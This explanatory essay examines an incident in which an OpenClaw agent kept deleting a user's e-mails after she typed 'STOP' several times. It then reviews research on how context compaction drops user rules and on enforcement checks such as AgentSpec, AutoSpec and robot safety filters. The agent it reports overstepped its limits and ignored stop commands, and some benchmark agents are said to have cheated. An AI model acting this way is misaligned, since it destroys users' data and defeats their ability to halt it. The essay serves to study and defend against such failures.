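Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on his blog and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. A note in one command described a "nuclear option" of throwing away everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's list of e-mails to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

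Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 e-mails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" e-mails. Both rely on what Yue reported.

She also gave the explanation, writing that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which shortened the conversation and lost her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) relays TechCrunch's suggestion that the agent may have gone back to what it had been doing in the test inbox. Neither account explains why the agent ignored the later messages, which were new and should not have needed summarising. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have read them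 and continued anyway. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model reading anything.

### How a summary can drop a rule

A language model keeps no memory between actions. For each decision, the surrounding program sends it the conversation so far, including the results of earlier commands. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, known as its context window. When the history approaches that limit, the program usually has a model summarise it, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. Most agent programs do this when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

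Compaction changes the policy's state (the text it acts on) but not the policy itself, and the new text may no longer contain the rule. The summariser keeps only parts of the earlier text, selected mainly so that the task can continue. It can shorten "Suggest deletions and wait" to "delete old e-mails", and the summary would not look wrong to anyone who had not seen the original.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave the agent an inbox, tools for listing, reading and deleting e-mails, and almost the same instruction as Yue's. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), the program compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion.

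| | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule (about 37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8 per cent). Restating the rule did not undo all the harm, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task. One summary had changed it to deleting promotional e-mails and spam.

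The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible. To confirm it, someone would need to see the summary that her own agent was working from.

### Asking the agent afterwards

After the agent stopped, Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star.

The agent's admission is almost useless as evidence of what it had in its text when it deleted the first e-mail. Taken literally, the admission contradicts Yue's explanation that the agent had lost the instruction. But her question contained the instruction, so a model that had never seen it before could have given the same reply. Models are also poor at describing their own behaviour. A log of what the program sent to the model at the time of that first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

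The agent's promise is worth a little more because the agent also added a rule to a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. An apology in the conversation could vanish at the next summary. But TechBriefly describes the new rule as a ban on autonomous bulk actions, and Yue's instruction had covered every action. An agent that deleted e-mails one at a time could break hers while following the new one. The agent could presumably also change the rule, since it wrote the file itself.

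### How often rules survive a long task

Other agents have failed in the same way as Yue's. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested agents built on seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. No agent broke the rule while it was in its context. After one compaction, the agents broke it in 30 per cent of trials, and the rate ranged from 0 to 59 per cent depending on the model.

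Other tests by Chen suggest that the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations. The model GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary left the rule out, and obeyed again when Chen put it back into the same summary. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

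Violations rose most for rules that a model could not have learned in training. They rose by 50 percentage points for company policies such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against hazards that models already tend to avoid, such as wiping a live database. Yue's instruction is the same kind of rule as the spending limit, since deleting old e-mails is not generally wrong.

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on longer tasks. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It is told once not to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. The first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules on average, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule seldom comes back. The summaries omitted rules even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints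 that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

Scores on that benchmark hardly depended on how early the agents compacted, so a developer who looked only at scores could easily miss that the rules had been lost. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules made agents cheat, since the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

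The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them overall. Only 6.2 per cent of requirements about what to build were lost, compared with 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets what it is building can reread its own code, but the code doesn't record an instruction such as "Don't touch the login page".

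Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses, with only 17 per cent of constraints surviving on average. They used mostly smaller models and inserted each constraint into a long conversation about other things, which probably made it look unimportant. But even among constraints that people had written into real coding tasks, no summariser preserved more than 28.6 per cent. Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive by calling it important. In one set of tests, this raised the survival rate with the best summariser from 24 to 38 per cent.

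Both studies found that keeping the rule away from the summariser works far better. Chen copied the rule unchanged into the text after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the program then attached to the summary. The list captured more than 90 per cent of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54 per cent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 per cent.

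### A rule in full view

Preserving the sentence does not guarantee that the agent will obey it, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule show. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem on simulated robot arms, which are controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Peng and colleagues trained separate copies of each of three models on demonstrations that always obeyed the safety rule. The instruction omitted the rule for one copy, stated it in English for another, and gave it as a temporal logic formula for a third. In the Jar tasks, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it. In the Stack tasks, it had to handle stacked objects without dropping or toppling any. A separate program checked every run but never intervened.

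The table gives the share of runs that broke the rule. It excludes runs in which the robot touched nothing relevant, because otherwise an arm that never moved would count as perfectly safe.

| Task and model | No rule | Rule in English | Rule as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39% | 26% | 31% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 49% | 36% | 43% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 70% | 58% | 67% |
| Stack, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30% | 38% | 37% |
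| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 62% | 69% | 60% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 78% | 75% | 81% |

In the Jar tasks, stating the rule in English reduced violations by 11 to 13 percentage points for every model, but the best robot still broke the rule in a quarter of its runs. In the Stack tasks, the English rule made two of the three models worse. With only 26 Jar tasks and 28 Stack tasks, each run three times, many of the individual differences could be chance, though this is less likely for the improvement that all three models showed on Jar. Peng and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may help only with tasks a robot can already handle, but Jar and Stack also differ in other ways.

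The formula constrained the robot no more than the English sentence did, because the robot received both as text. The effect would have been different if the checking program had used the formula to stop the arm.

### A rule the agent cannot forget

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing checks that do intervene. Each rule names a trigger event, one or more conditions and a response. When the event occurs, the program checks the conditions. If they all hold, it can ask the user, make the model reconsider, carry out a different action or stop the agent. In the paper's example, a banking agent must ask before it sends money to anyone outside the user's family.

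A rule for Yue's inbox could look like this:

```
rule @ask_before_changing_inbox
trigger
    RunCommand
check
    changes_mailbox
    !approved_by_user
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Yue's agent worked by running typed commands, so any command triggers the rule. Before the command runs, `changes_mailbox` returns "true" if it would delete, archive or move a message. The exclamation mark means "not", so the other condition holds unless Yue has already approved the change. If both conditions hold, the agent pauses and shows her the command. It continues if she agrees and ends the task if she refuses.

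Compaction cannot remove this rule, because it was never part of the conversation. Each deletion has to wait for an answer, even if the agent forgets the rule or doesn't read messages telling it to stop. Malomgré and Simoens also checked rules at every step, but their checks only lowered a reward during training, while this rule holds back the action.

The rule works only if its conditions are correct. Someone has to write `changes_mailbox`, which might miss a command that starts a saved script. The record of what Yue has approved must come from her own clicks, because a record based on the agent's summary could contain an approval she never gave. Yue would also be tempted to approve two hundred separate requests without reading them. One request listing every proposed deletion would be closer to what she originally wanted.

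Running the checks takes little time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun found that evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, while an average coding task took 25.4 seconds. Blocking harmless actions is a bigger problem. Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions in one category. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but it also completed fewer of its harmless tasks, 54.26 per cent instead of 58.62. In tests with risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of them run after finding that they could do no harm. About one flag in six was therefore a false alarm, even though all the requests came from a collection of dangerous ones.

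The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the household robot's perfect score is weak evidence that such rules would catch hazards nobody has described. In a further test, rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught 87 per cent of the risky programs. Some of its rules covered only the sensitive files that had appeared in its examples. Others were too broad. For example, a rule against harmful spills banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

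### Learning exceptions from corrections

People who use such rules soon find out where they are too strict or too lax, and *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses that experience to revise AgentSpec rules. It starts with an expert's rules and recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the false alarms and the missed dangers, then uses inductive logic programming, as Symplex does, to look for conditions that distinguish the two. It can add or drop a condition, add an exception or add an alternative rule, and it keeps the revision that scores best on the labelled runs before repeating the process.

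Suppose that Yue's rule keeps interrupting her about expired calendar invitations, and she always lets the agent delete them. The program could change the rule's conditions to

$$\textit{changes\_mailbox} \wedge \neg\textit{approved\_by\_user} \wedge \neg\textit{expired\_invitation}.$$

If the agent then forwarded a private message to a stranger and she labelled that run unsafe, the program could add another rule about sending private information to unknown addresses.

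On programming tasks, the revisions cut false alarms from 31 to 2 and missed dangers from 1 to 0. On household tasks, where the original rules had been too lax, they cut missed dangers from 35 to 3 but raised false alarms from 0 to 4. The household figures appear to cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, including those the program had learned from, so a separate test on new tasks is a better guide. There, the revised household rules caught 89 per cent of unsafe runs, and 80 per cent of their alarms were correct. The revised programming rules caught 92 per cent of unsafe runs with no false alarms.

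The program can only combine conditions that somebody has already written, and each of the two areas had 16 to 24 of them. Without a condition for expired invitations, it could not learn that exception. Ma and colleagues point out that the remaining mistakes show where a new condition would help.

The labels can also cause trouble, because Ma and colleagues propose collecting them from users' everyday approvals and refusals. If Yue approves a few deletions without looking, the program may add an exception based on those approvals, and the agent will then stop asking her about similar e-mails. She could at least read the exception and remove it. Ten practitioners compared these rules with a language model's safety verdicts. For ease of improvement, they rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 and the verdicts 2.73.

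### Filters that take a constraint in words

A program can inspect a typed command before it runs, but a robot arm's next movement is just a few numbers, and whether it is safe depends on what is nearby. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a neural network to judge whether a movement is safe under a constraint stated in ordinary language, such as "avoid the milk box". One network handles many constraints and works separately from the policy that moves the arm.

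The method starts with a safety margin $h(s)$, which here is the arm's distance from the forbidden object minus the smallest distance allowed. A negative margin counts as a collision. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. In words, $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the arm will ever have if it moves as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, a collision is already unavoidable, even if the arm has not yet touched anything. This is the same kind of foresight that lets a shield brake before the cliff edge. The network estimates the corresponding value for each movement the policy proposes. If the estimate is too low, the filter tries out other movements and picks the one closest to the original that it rates as safe.

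With camera images as input, the filter reduced collisions in a grasping task from 76 to 46 per cent of trials. The robot always completed the task without the filter, but only 40 per cent of the time with it. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 per cent, but the share of dirt that the robot removed fell from 62 to 6 per cent.

The wording of the constraint made a difference. In another grasping test, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards one of two objects. The arm hit the object named in the constraint 26 per cent of the time and touched the unnamed one 74 per cent of the time, so the filter was not simply avoiding everything. With objects new to the filter, the arm hit the named one 52 per cent of the time.

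A summary cannot remove a constraint from this filter, but a neural network still has to interpret the constraint's wording, and Tabbara and colleagues do not guarantee that the robot will obey it. They also could not rely on an existing model to judge whether a constraint had been broken. They tested eleven models that read both images and text on whether a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The model with the highest overall accuracy detected only 56 per cent of the cases in which the robot had disturbed one.

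### Dangers that nobody wrote down

AgentSpec's conditions can be exact, but they cover only the dangers that someone thought of. The inbox rule would hold back a deletion but not an e-mail that the agent decided to send in Yue's name. A list of permitted actions would also block unforeseen dangers, but it would block every harmless action missing from the list too, which could make a general assistant very tiresome to use.

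Yue could have given the agent read-only access to her inbox with little inconvenience. It only needed to read her e-mails to suggest which ones to delete, and she could then have deleted them herself.
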